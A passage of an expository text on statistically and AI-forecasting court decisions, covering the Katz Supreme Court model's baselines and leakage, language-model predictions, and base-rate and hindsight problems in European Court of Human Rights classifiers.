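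Katz and colleagues retrain the model at the start of each term on all earlier terms. The prediction for a case argued in January therefore uses no decisions from the term that began in October. For 1816, the first term they predict, the forest has 125 trees, five for each of the 25 preceding terms. Each later term adds five trees to the existing ones. When a justice joins or leaves, the program grows a new forest. The researchers add trees instead of growing a new forest every year because it is faster and the predictions change less from one term to the next. Support vector machines, which the European study used, and neural networks both did worse in their tests.

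### The delay between argument and decision

One computed column holds the time between a case's oral argument and its decision. It helps because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. Katz and colleagues note that in each of the three most recent terms, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions were 9–0. The full delay is unknown until the decision arrives, but they write that in live use the column would start at zero and rise as time passed. The prediction would change with it, so the model would need no information from the future.

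This defence works only for a forecast made just before the decision, when the wait so far equals the whole wait. In the training data, a delay of 30 days means that the Court decided the case within a month, probably without dissent. A pending case that has waited 30 days may be a bitter dispute that the Court will not settle until June, but the program will treat it as a quick one. Every case in the historical test had its final delay filled in, so the 70.2% is the accuracy of forecasts made just before the ruling. A litigant who needs a forecast months earlier cannot count on that accuracy.

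Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, says that the timing of a decision may count as leakage, depending on what the forecast is for. He retrained the 2017 model on cases since 1946 and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model got 75% of the cases right using all its columns and 73% using only those known at the time of argument. The Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so the difference is about one case.

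Kaufman and colleagues found that variables available only after oral argument, such as the month of the ruling, had a bigger effect on the accuracy of the model's predecessor. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014), by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, reported that this earlier model was 69.7% accurate for 1953 to 2013. Kaufman and colleagues rebuilt it for 2005 to 2015 without those variables, and its accuracy fell far short of the published figure. Accuracy returned to about that figure when they put the variables back.

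### Seventy per cent against what?

Lawyers' usual rule of thumb is to predict reversal, since justices who agree with a lower court's ruling have little reason to take the case. Over the 35 terms before the study, the Court reversed in 63% of cases, and 57% of the justices' votes were to reverse. But for most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, and between 1816 and 2015 it reversed in only 40% of cases. Always predicting reversal therefore does badly over the whole period, although it does well in recent terms.

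Katz and colleagues therefore built two baselines that adapt. One predicts the most common outcome across all previous terms. It still predicts "affirm" for the modern Court, because recent decades of reversals have not outweighed the affirmances of the nineteenth century, and it has done poorly for the last fifty years. The other uses only the previous ten terms. They chose ten because it worked best on the same cases they were testing, which gives this baseline an unfair advantage over the model.

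| Rule or model | Period | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 70.2% |
| Commonest outcome of the last ten terms | 1816–2015 | 67.5% |
| Always affirm | 1816–2015 | 60% |
| Always reverse | 1816–2015 | 40% |
| Always reverse | last 35 terms | 63% |

The model's advantage over a simple rule ranges from less than three points to thirty, depending on the row. The ten-term rule is the fairest comparison over two centuries, because a person could have applied it in any year without knowing how the Court would change. The model is 2.7 points more accurate than that rule, which amounts to not quite four more cases predicted correctly in an average term. With 28,000 cases, a gain of that size is very unlikely to be chance, and over the last hundred years it was nearly five points. The model finds only half of all reversals and is right in two thirds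 of the cases where it predicts one, compared with 47% and 63% for the ten-term rule.

The gain looks larger on votes, 71.9% against 66.2%, but the 71.9% does not fit the researchers' other results. They report that the model correctly classified 48% of votes to reverse and 84% of all other votes. Weighting these figures by the number of votes in each group gives an accuracy of about 70%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. When the model must distinguish all three kinds of vote (affirm, reverse and other), its accuracy is 64%.

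Baselines from the wrong period have also distorted comparisons between models. Kaufman and colleagues list the 2017 model as 2.2 points better than always predicting that the petitioner wins, and claim that their own model almost triples that gain. They got the 2.2 points by subtracting 67.98%, the share of cases that petitioners have won since 2000, from the 70.2% accuracy that Katz and colleagues measured over two centuries. The difference doesn't measure how well the 2017 model did after 2000 or in the nineteenth century, when petitioners won less often.

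### The dip under Chief Justice Roberts

Katz and colleagues report that the 2017 model clearly outperformed both the ten-term rule and "always reverse" for more than a century, but that its performance relative to both dipped under John Roberts, who became Chief Justice in 2005. They say they cannot tell whether the Court's inner workings have changed, but that the Roberts Court appears less predictable than its predecessors.

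Tests by Kaufman and colleagues point to another explanation, which is that the database's case variables left out much of the information needed to predict the Roberts Court's decisions. They trained several kinds of model on the Court's cases from 2005 to 2015, and none that used only those variables beat the rule of always predicting a win for the petitioner. Their method, which adds small trees one at a time and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, was 60.6% accurate with those variables, more than seven points below the rule. When they added information from the oral arguments, accuracy rose to 74%, six points above the rule, so the decisions were partly predictable.

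Human forecasters did better than the 2017 model in the same years. In 2009 Josh Blackman, later one of the model's three creators, launched FantasySCOTUS, a league whose players predict the justices' votes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he calls it the makings of a "nascent prediction market" and says that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, tested ways of combining the players' predictions into one forecast. The best was right in 80.8% of cases, according to Legal Futures' *Crowdsourcing can accurately predict court decisions*. Some of that lead probably comes from picking the best method after trying several. Still, all the predictions concern the Roberts Court, since the league did not exist before 2009, and a crowd could hardly have done so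 well if the Court's decisions had become close to random.

The crowd had more information than the model. Players can follow the oral argument and the news and change their predictions until the ruling comes out, while the experts of 2002 had to make theirs before the argument. Crowd accuracy also varies from year to year. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports 83.05% for the 2023 term and 76.36% (42 of 55 cases) for the 2024 term.

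### What oral argument adds

The justices' questions at oral argument often show which way they lean. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) gives an example from the second argument in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Voting Rights Act case. Several conservative justices had questioned race-conscious redistricting, and Fox News reported that the majority seemed ready to weaken the Act.

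Kaufman and colleagues turned oral argument transcripts into 55 variables and combined them with the coded case data. Their model correctly predicted 74.04% of outcomes between 2005 and 2015, while always predicting a win for the petitioner was correct 67.98% of the time. They describe this as about seven more correct cases a year out of eighty, although six percentage points of eighty cases is closer to five. The gain was largest in 6–3 decisions, where the model scored 73% and the petitioner rule 60%. In 5–4 decisions, which often attract the most attention, the model scored only 66% and the rule 62%.

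These scores come from tenfold cross-validation, which puts cases from the same term in both the training and test sets. Stiglitz objects that cases in one term share influences, such as the relations among the justices at the time or the administration's attitude to the Court. A model trained on some of a term's cases can pick up those influences, which are not available to a forecaster working before the term. The 74% is therefore probably somewhat too high as an estimate of accuracy in forecasting outcomes, and it is not comparable with the 70.2% of the 2017 model, which never trained on the term it was predicting.

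*Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) predicts one justice's vote from the votes of the other eight in the same case. This is a good way to study how justices group together, but it can't be used to forecast decisions, because the outcome is already public by the time those eight votes are.

### Language models and the most recent terms

Stiglitz trained a language model on the kinds of material that lawyers read. He started from Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, meaning that he continued its training on examples of the new task. The examples came from the lower-court rulings, briefs and argument transcripts of the 2010 to 2023 terms, together with the votes of the justices. He then tested the model on the 2024 term. It had to make its prediction at the end of the oral argument,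 without knowing how long the Court would take. He also tested earlier models and simple rules on the same term:

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| 2017 model, all variables | 75% | 68% |
| 2017 model, only variables known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Always reverse | 73% | 65% |
| Six-variable model from the 2002 contest, simplified and retrained | 72% | 68% |

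With the information available at argument, the 2017 model predicted case outcomes exactly as well as the rule "always reverse". The language model beat that rule by nine points, about five cases, and the crowd by about three. Its 82% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so one term is not enough to show whether it is better than the crowd. The crowd was clearly better at predicting votes. Stiglitz himself urges caution because the number of cases is small.

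The accuracy figures also don't show how much better the language model is at recognising votes to affirm. Macro F1, a score from 0 to 1, combines how often predictions of each outcome are right with how many of its actual occurrences the model finds, then averages the outcomes equally. The "always reverse" rule scores 0.40 because it never finds a vote to affirm. Stiglitz calculates a score of 0.62 for the 2017 model over its original two centuries, and his language model scores 0.72 on the 2024 term.

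He also checked whether the model's probabilities were reliable, a check that earlier researchers on Supreme Court votes had not reported. If they were, about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance of being a reversal would be reversals. On average, the probabilities were off by about six percentage points. Their average squared error was 0.17, compared with 0.35 for "always reverse" (lower is better). That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because "always reverse" treats every reversal as certain. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the term's actual rate, would score 0.23. Against that baseline the model's improvement is 0.06, about a third of the 0.18 improvement over "always reverse".

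Stiglitz trained a second version without the argument data to measure how much the data help. The data greatly improved the forecasts for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly improved those for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The model was also right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court usually releases its most contested rulings. Stiglitz's explanation is that these cases divide the justices along familiar ideological lines.

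Language models train on huge amounts of internet text, which may include reports of the rulings they are later asked to predict. Stiglitz's base model could not have had this problem, since Meta released it in July 2024 and the test term opened that October. But he used other, newer language models to extract the legal issues and stakes from the filings. If their training data included reports of the rulings, their summaries could contain hints of the outcome. This is only a possibility, and he instructed his system to draw on court documents and leave out commentary.

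Stiglitz also cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues, who prompted several general-purpose language models without extra training. The models correctly predicted 76 to 82% of the cases from the 2023 term, just below that year's crowd. That term ended in the summer of 2024, so models trained on later data may have reproduced rulings from that data. The result counts as forecasting only for models with an earlier cutoff.

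The 2025 term gives a cleaner test because its rulings came after the tested models' training had ended. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released before the term opened on 6 October 2025, to predict every argued case. They found some predictions surprisingly accurate but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, which a forecaster can apply without analysing the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. The 2002 model made the same kind of error in *Breuer*.

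Other forecasts for that term were recorded before the rulings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* describes SCOTUSbot, which simulates each justice from past votes, speeches and writings, and calls two earlier versions "reasonably accurate" on important rulings. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with it on some of the term's most consequential cases. Accuracy on such selected cases may differ from accuracy on the whole docket, as it did in Stiglitz's results for June.

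In an experiment published in The National Law Review, lawyers gave three commercial legal AI products the materials in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone location data, after the argument but before the decision. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. One case shows little about accuracy, and a rule that always predicts reversal would have given the same answer.

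Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in April 2026 that successful AI predictions of the Court's decisions show that it is "way too predictable". The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'* (2026) illustrated her remark with the 2017 model's accuracy figures of 70.2% and 71.9%. In the last full term before she spoke, predicting a reversal every time would have been right in 73% of the cases.

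## What an accuracy figure says about a real caseload

At the U.S. Supreme Court, the rule "always predict a reversal" is hard to beat because reversals are common. Aletras and colleagues tested their classifier for the European Court of Human Rights on a balanced sample, where always predicting a violation would be right only half the time. The court's actual judgments are far more one-sided. Its annual table *Violations by Article and by State* lists 891 judgments for 2014, of which 756 found at least one violation and 101 found none. For 2025 the court counted 914 judgments, 816 with a violation and 80 without. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 85% of the 2014 judgments and 89% of those from 2025.

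### How often a given answer is right

On a balanced sample, a classifier's accuracy is the average of its success rates on violations and non-violations. The 2016 study gives only the average, so this section assumes for now that its classifier is right 79% of the time on each type of case.

A lawyer deciding whether to take a case needs a different number. She has the classifier's answer and wants to know how often answers of that kind turn out to be right. Statisticians call this precision, and it depends on the base rate, which here means how common violations are among the cases she is asking about:

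precision of "violation" = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

precision of "no violation" = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + pm]

Here p is the base rate of violations, m is the share of violations that the classifier misses, and f is the share of non-violations that it reports as violations. In each formula, the numerator is the share of all cases in which the classifier gives the answer in question and is right, and the denominator adds the cases in which it gives that answer and is wrong. If p is 0.5 and both error rates are 0.21, both precisions are 79%. With the same error rates and any other base rate, at least one of the precisions is different.

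Article 13 of the Convention guarantees an effective remedy in the national courts. The group that could not reproduce the 2016 results counted the Court's Article 13 judgments in English in September 2017 and found 1,230 with a violation and 170 without. A classifier that is right 79% of the time on each outcome would sort them like this:

| Classifier's answer | Court found a violation | Court found none | Answers that are right |
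|---|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | 972 | 36 | 96% |
| "No violation" | 258 | 134 | 34% |

The model gets 79% of the 1,400 cases right, but always answering "violation" would get 88% right. Its "no violation" predictions are wrong about two times in three, so a lawyer who relied on them would turn away nearly two winning clients for every losing one.

If only 1 case in 100 is a violation, as might be true among all the applications people send to Strasbourg, then 10,000 applications include 100 violations, and the classifier finds 79 of them. It also reports a violation in 2,079 of the other 9,900, so only 3.7% of its 2,158 "violation" answers are correct. A "violation" answer multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. This turns even odds into 3.8 to 1, which is 79%, but turns odds of 1 to 99 into 3.8 to 99, which is 3.7%.

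Assuming equal error rates makes little difference to these results. The same group's classifier for Article 6 recognised 397 of 458 non-violations and 346 of 458 violations. With those rates, a third of the "no violation" answers would be right in the first example, and 5% of the "violation" answers in the second.

### Why researchers balance their samples

Without balancing, a program that trains on 1,230 violations and 170 non-violations can score 88% by always answering "violation". If the researchers remove 1,060 of the violations at random, the program can only beat 50% by finding words that distinguish the two outcomes. That suits a study of which features of a judgment go with which result, the subject of most of the analysis by Aletras and colleagues. *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (Pasquale and Cashwell, 2018), the most detailed legal critique of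 the 2016 study, counts the random discarding among the study's limitations but notes that it is normal practice with support vector machines.

Accuracy on a balanced test can mislead when researchers treat it as the accuracy to expect on future cases. They can train a classifier on balanced data and still test it on the natural mix of outcomes. If the classifier gives probabilities, they can also correct these for the base rate by multiplying the odds, as above. A support vector machine gives only a score, which must first be converted into a probability.

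Later researchers often report more than accuracy. The group that counted the Article 13 cases gives precision and recall for each outcome. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the classifier finds. Stiglitz uses macro F1 for the Supreme Court. In the Article 13 example, the classifier has a macro F1 of 0.67 and the rule "always violation" has 0.47, so the classifier scores higher on this measure even though it is less accurate. Macro F1 also depends on the base rate. With 1 violation in 100 cases, the same classifier scores 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 for always answering "no violation".

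### How many applications succeed

The European Court of Human Rights' statistics allow a rough check of the one-in-100 assumption. Aletras and colleagues give totals of 891 judgments and some 83,700 rejected or struck-out applications for 2015, but these are the 2014 figures, according to the Court's *Analysis of statistics 2014* (2015). The Court's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) lists 823 judgments for 2015 and 43,135 rejected or struck-out applications, about half the previous year's number of such applications.

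A single judgment can also cover several applications, and the 891 judgments of 2014 covered 2,388. The Court therefore turned away 35 applications for each one that received a judgment. Counting judgments instead of applications would put that figure at 94. The difference between the two counts has since grown, with 914 judgments covering 7,011 applications in 2025.

The table below counts applications throughout. Its later rows come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) and *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026). The last column shows how many of the classifier's "violation" predictions would be right if every judgment found a violation and no other application contained one.

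| Period | Decided by judgment | Rejected or struck out | Share decided by judgment | "Violation" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,388 | 83,675 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 2015 | 2,441 | 43,135 | 5.4% | 18% |
| 2024 | 10,829 | 25,990 | 29.4% | 61% |
| 2025 | 7,011 | 31,562 | 18.2% | 46% |
| January to October 2026 | 3,687 | 23,207 | 13.7% | 37% |

The same program, with the same error rates, would look six times as reliable in 2024 as in 2014. The 2024 figure is high largely because the Court cleared large groups of similar cases that year, including 5,298 priority applications against Russia. One in 100 is too low an estimate of the share of applications that succeed at all in recent years. But each of the 2016 classifiers covers a single article of the Convention. In 2014, under 3% of applications received a judgment, so the share that ended in a violation of a given article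 could easily have been below 1 in 100.

Settlements also make violations harder to count. In 2014 the Court struck out 2,198 applications, almost as many as its judgments covered, after a friendly settlement or a unilateral declaration, in which the government offers redress without the applicant's agreement. Many of the applicants presumably had good cases, and counting all these applications as violations would raise the 2014 base rate from 2.8% to 5.3%. Anyone training a program on applications would have to decide how to label those struck out this way.

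### Which cases reach the data

These calculations keep the error rates fixed at 21% and change only the base rate. In practice the error rates would change too, because the applications the Court turns away differ from the judgments in the sample.

Pasquale and Cashwell point out that the admissibility rules are largely procedural, so the data leave out cases that a legal rule decided regardless of the facts. Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell five months after the final national ruling, one month too late. His application describes the cell in the same words as a successful one, so a classifier that relies on those words will probably predict a violation. Many inadmissible applications may be easy for a program to spot in other ways, for instance because they describe no breach of any right. But the 2016 classifiers learned from cases that had passed the admissibility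 stage, so nobody knows whether they would make more or fewer errors on the rest. Even the 2021 forecasting test, which used communicated cases, covered only applications that had passed the first sorting.

The sample is also limited to judgments in English. Pasquale and Cashwell estimate that these make up about a third of the Court's decisions, because 18,438 of the 55,571 documents in its database in September 2017 were in English. That probably overstates how many judgments are left out. The Court delivered only about 19,000 judgments between 2000 and that date, so the total must include other documents or several language versions of the same judgment. They also find the restriction strange, since a program that counts n-grams ignores meaning. However, French and English judgments share hardly any n-grams, so each language would need its own classifier and training cases. The restriction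 matters most if the Court tends to write its judgments against certain states in French, because those states would then be under-represented.

The study covers only Articles 3, 6 and 8, which leaves out large parts of the Court's work. In 2025 the Court found breaches of Article 5, the right to liberty, in 281 judgments, more than for any other article except Article 6. It found breaches of Article 10, on freedom of expression, in 145, about as many as for Article 8.

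Selection also happens before a court is involved. Aletras and colleagues cite a 1984 paper by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that the disputes that reach judgment are mostly the uncertain ones. Suppose a company sues for €100,000 and a trial would cost each side €15,000. If both sides think the company has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain €45,000 from a trial and its opponent expects to lose €75,000, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both. They will go to trial only if the company rates its chances more than 30 percentage points higher than its opponent does. When the evidence clearly favours one side, both estimates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%, so they cannot differ by that much. Most trials are therefore of doubtful cases, and if both sides have the same amount at stake and are equally good at estimating, claimants win roughly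 half of them.

Strasbourg judgments do not fit Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs win about half of the cases that reach judgment. If they did, a classifier trained on them would have learned from the hardest cases and might do better on ordinary disputes. But in 2025 there were ten judgments with a violation for every one without. One reason is that the Court removes weak applications before judgment. Another is that a large share of its judgments concern questions it has already settled. Committees, which take these repetitive cases, delivered 622 of the 914 judgments in 2025, and Chambers delivered only 286. The cases with uncertain outcomes are probably concentrated in the Chambers.

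This could affect the 2016 sample, and balancing would make it worse. The non-violations probably came mostly from contested cases, while many of the randomly chosen violations may have been repetitive. A classifier could then score well by telling routine judgments from contested ones, as the Article 6 topic made up of standard court words seems to do. The published data do not show how many violations were routine. If many were, the 79% accuracy overstates how well the classifier would do on contested cases, where a forecast would be most useful.

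### Choosing which applications to hear first

Aletras and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could eventually help the Court deal first with applications in which a violation seems very likely. They think this could shorten the Court's delays and encourage applications from people who are put off by the long wait.

A classifier with low precision can still help decide which files to read first. In the example with 10,000 applications and 100 violations, the Court's lawyers could start with the 2,158 applications that the classifier had marked. These make up about a fifth of the files and would include 79 of the violations, compared with about 22 in a random selection of the same size. The other 21 applicants with good cases would be moved behind the marked files, most of which contain no violation. They would wait longer for a decision, and they would lose their cases if the Court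 never reached their files.

The gain also depends on how the Court already sorts applications, and by 2016 it was good at removing weak ones. In 2011 more than 100,000 applications were awaiting a decision by a single judge, and by the end of 2015 the Court had cut that number to about 3,200 by reorganising the work of its filtering section. Of the 64,850 applications still pending, about 30,500 were repetitive, so the Court already had a good idea of the outcome. Another 11,500 were priority cases, which it moves forward because they are important, not because they are likely to succeed. That left about 19,600 ordinary applications that might have gained from a forecast, and these were probably the hardest to predict.

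Ranking applications by the probability of a violation would also conflict with the Court's priorities. A classifier is more confident about cases that resemble many earlier ones, such as complaints about slow trials, than about new legal questions. Since 2021 the Court has instead picked out the ordinary cases with the greatest "impact", for example because they raise an important legal issue, and handled them first. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the average time for examining such applications has fallen from 64 to 28 months.

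Pasquale and Cashwell object that triage would judge people by their resemblance to past applicants. The topic that most strongly indicates a violation of Article 8 includes the words "son" and "russian", so they warn that the system might put sons before daughters, or Russians before Poles. The topic is about deaths in military operations, so "son" is some evidence of the facts, but it would still give a parent whose son had died an advantage over one whose daughter had. They also expect such a system to reinforce itself. If the Court hears one type of case first, that type will be over-represented in its next judgments, and so in the next round of training data.

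They also suggest, less convincingly, that a program could reach 79% by chance if researchers gave it enough irrelevant variables, such as the size of the judges' shirt buttons and the calories in their breakfasts. Cross-validation protects against this, because a chance pattern in nine parts of the data will rarely hold in the tenth. The risk remains only if researchers try many versions and publish the best.

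The Court has shown some interest in automation. A 2021 post on Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, took a speech by Robert Spano, then the Court's President, as a sign that automated decisions would soon be part of the procedure. The author objected that such a system could learn discriminatory patterns from the Court's past cases. In May 2026 Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, advised a Council of Europe drafting group to reject AI that predicts violations. She also opposed using AI for admissibility decisions that involve a lot of discretion, such as whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded". Her talk, printed in the Steering Committee for Human Rights' *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), gives several reasons. The Court's decisions are final, so applicants cannot appeal against a mistake.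 For some rights, such as the ban on slavery and forced labour, there are only a handful of cases to learn from. People who check a program's recommendations also tend either to approve them without thinking or to dismiss them even when they are right.

A fair test of triage would need the applications, including the ones the Court rejected, and only the Court has those. The Court says it is exploring AI strictly for administrative work, with no role in its decisions. Pending applications fell to 53,450 by the end of 2025 but rose again to 59,800 by the end of October 2026.

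## Case facts written after the outcome was known

The 2016 classifiers learned from judgments that the Court wrote after deciding the cases, a problem that correcting for the base rate does not fix. Pasquale and Cashwell objected that the researchers claimed to "predict" a decision from material that the Court released with it. They compared this to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a list of the nutrients on the judge's plate at the time. They argued that a system that really predicted would use the parties' filings or other information from before the judgment.

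If the Court's account of the facts closely matched the application, a program would learn the same patterns from either, and it would matter little that the Court wrote its account after the outcome was known. The dispute is therefore about how closely they match. Aletras and colleagues had no applications to compare with the judgments, so they had to argue that the Circumstances section was an adequate substitute.

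### The case for using the Court's account

The European Court has little power to establish facts itself. Aletras and colleagues point out that its case summaries mostly rely on the national courts that have already heard and dismissed the complaint, so more than one decision-maker has checked the account. The reviewer with a legal background, whose comments PeerJ published, replied that a program should then read the national courts' summaries directly. The reviewer added that the European Court considers different legal questions, so different facts may matter. For example, a national appeal court may ask whether a conviction is safe, while the European Court asks whether the trial breached Article 6.

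Aletras and colleagues also argued that the Court is unlikely to leave out a crucial event, because it cannot openly admit to bias and must at least frame its summaries neutrally. The reviewer was less worried about open bias than about the "perfectly rational differential emphasis" that the Court gives to facts it knows will matter.

After a cursory look at many cases, Aletras and colleagues added that the parties rarely dispute the facts in the Circumstances section and argue only about what those facts mean in law. Pasquale and Cashwell answered that the descriptions that matter are the ones the parties gave before the Court wrote its own. An applicant and a government may both accept a summary as accurate even though neither would have written it that way.

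Aletras and colleagues conceded that indirect bias was still possible. Their arguments make false or grossly one-sided summaries unlikely, but a classifier can predict the verdict even from accurate summaries if the Court chooses its facts somewhat differently when it finds a violation.

### How the choice of facts can reveal the verdict

Suppose a prisoner complains about his cell in an application that describes its size, the nine men he shared it with, a fever, a doctor who came late and the hours he spent each day in the workshop. If the judges find that the cell was too small, their reasoning will depend on measurements, so the Circumstances section will give the floor area and the number of beds, and may mention the workshop only briefly. If they find no violation because he spent much of the day outside the cell, the section will describe the workshop, the exercise yard and the daily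 timetable.

Both versions of the facts are true, and both parties could accept either. A classifier trained on many such judgments will learn to associate "exercise yard" with "no violation". That rule will work well on other judgments but badly on applications, because prisoners will mention the yard whether or not they go on to win. Pasquale and Cashwell call it cherry-picking when judges highlight facts that favour their ruling, and lemon-dropping when they leave out facts that do not.

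In many courts the facts are also in dispute until the judge settles them. According to Medvedeva and McBride, each side revises its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may change their earlier accounts at a hearing. The court then decides which version to accept and records only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a Chinese court. A landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent and other charges and submitted evidence that the restaurant had not moved out by 7 July 2023. The restaurant submitted a chat record to prove that it had closed on 31 May. The judge found that the restaurant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord about a quarter of the money claimed. A program given this finding as a "fact" no longer has to work out when the restaurant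 left, which the parties disputed.

Medvedeva and McBride discuss a system that uses a decision tree to predict decisions on the right to a fair trial. Its users have to answer questions about the case that only a judge can settle authoritatively, so they supply part of the decision that the system is supposed to predict.

### The same cases before and after judgment

In their earlier work on the European Court, Medvedeva and colleagues used the facts sections of judgments as input but left out the Court's legal arguments. They reasoned that the Court lists the facts when it communicates a case to the government, years before the judgment, and that these facts do not change afterward. They report that the data in the 2016 study still contained arguments that referred to the outcome, which made its results look too good. This fits the signs of leakage in the 2016 topics, such as the words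 about compensation.

In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues tested the assumption in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*. For each case, they collected the communicated case, which averaged about 1,800 words, and the facts section that the Court published with its final ruling, which averaged about 2,000. They matched the two texts by application number, so every model classified the same cases from either text.

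A case counted as a violation if the Court found a breach of at least one article, and as a non-violation if the Court found none or had declared the application inadmissible because the complaint lacked merit. Where one judgment covered several applications, the researchers randomly chose one communicated case to keep.

The models were trained on cases from earlier years and tested on cases from the next year, for instance trained on 2000 to 2018 and tested on 2019. The training cases were balanced by dropping older violations, but the test cases were left unbalanced, and 58% of those from 2019 were violations.

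The experiment compared three models. One was a linear support vector machine, like the one in the 2016 study, that used n-grams (sequences of words) up to five words long. The other two were versions of BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before researchers train it for a particular task. LEGAL-BERT learned these patterns from legal texts and reads at most 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. H-BERT reads a case paragraph by paragraph and then combines the results, but in this experiment it read only the first eight paragraphs, up to 128 tokens of each.

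The table gives the macro F1 for each test year.

| Model and text | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, final judgment | .75 | .78 | .78 | .79 | .62 |
| H-BERT, final judgment | .82 | .84 | .83 | .92 | .56 |
| LEGAL-BERT, final judgment | .82 | .84 | .86 | .90 | .57 |
| Support vector machine, communicated case | .64 | .65 | .66 | .65 | .61 |
| H-BERT, communicated case | .66 | .66 | .67 | .64 | .60 |
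| LEGAL-BERT, communicated case | .58 | .64 | .64 | .60 | .57 |
| *Number of training cases* | 640 | 976 | 1,386 | 1,806 | 2,264 |
| *Number of test cases* | 447 | 503 | 519 | 540 | 509 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored 11 to 30 points lower on the communicated cases than on the judgments. H-BERT had the best score on judgments, .92 in 2019, but the same kind of model scored .64 when forecasting outcomes from communicated cases. Accuracy fell from 92% to 65%, or about 146 more mistakes in 540 cases. Always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time that year, so H-BERT's lead over this rule shrank from 34 points to 7.

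The support vector machine, the simplest of the three models, made the best forecasts in 2019, with a macro F1 of .65 and an accuracy of 67%. In most years the neural networks were far better at classifying judgments, but H-BERT's forecasts were never more than two points better than the support vector machine's, and LEGAL-BERT's were always worse. A researcher who chose a model by its score on judgments would have picked H-BERT or LEGAL-BERT, whose advantage mostly disappears in forecasting.

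The training set for 2019 was almost three times as large as the one for 2016, but the support vector machine's forecasts improved by only one point and H-BERT's got slightly worse. The comparison is rough because the test cases differ from year to year, but it gives little reason to expect that a larger collection of communicated cases would close the gap.

### What caused the drop

The facts in a judgment are slightly longer than a communicated case, so the support vector machine, which reads the whole text, had more to learn from. Medvedeva and colleagues cut the middle out of each judgment's facts until the two texts were about the same length. The model scored .77 for 2018 and .83 for 2019 on the shortened texts, compared with .78 and .79 on the full ones. Length was not the reason for the gap in scores between judgments and communicated cases, and they concluded that the final ruling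 affects how the Court formulates the facts.

The Court's hindsight probably explains part of the difference between scores on final judgments and scores on communicated cases, but the two texts also differ in content. The communicated case contains only the applicant's side, while the final judgment includes the government's reply. Watson and colleagues point out that a program working from earlier documents may do worse both because the text no longer leaks the outcome and because it lacks relevant information. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Either way, the score on communicated cases is the relevant one for forecasts made when the Court communicates a case, because neither the Court's hindsight nor the government's reply is available yet.

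Another possible cause is the type of document. LEGAL-BERT could process only about the first fifth of an average facts section. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening paragraphs are mostly about the applicant and the procedure, and that the events behind the complaint tend to come later. Yet LEGAL-BERT classified 90% of the 2019 cases correctly from these openings. It is hard to see how an introduction to the applicant could contain enough information to predict so accurately whether the state had violated a right.

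The non-violations included applications that the Court had declared inadmissible, which it publishes as decisions instead of judgments. If decisions and judgments open with different stock phrases, a network could score well by telling the two kinds of document apart. The researchers did not test this inference, but the weights in the support vector machine are consistent with it. The 100 n-grams with the most weight averaged 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 words in the communicated cases, and longer n-grams are more likely to be set phrases. The researchers give "public prosecutor" and "minor offences" as examples from the communicated cases.

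### The results for 2020

In 2020, the scores on judgments fell sharply, although the models had more training data than in any other year. H-BERT recognised 92% of the non-violations but only 38% of the violations. Its accuracy was 56%, below the 67% it would have reached by always answering "violation". The researchers called the result an anomaly after finding nothing unusual in the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the states involved, the format of the judgments or the Court's policies. The pandemic was an unlikely cause because the cases had begun years earlier.

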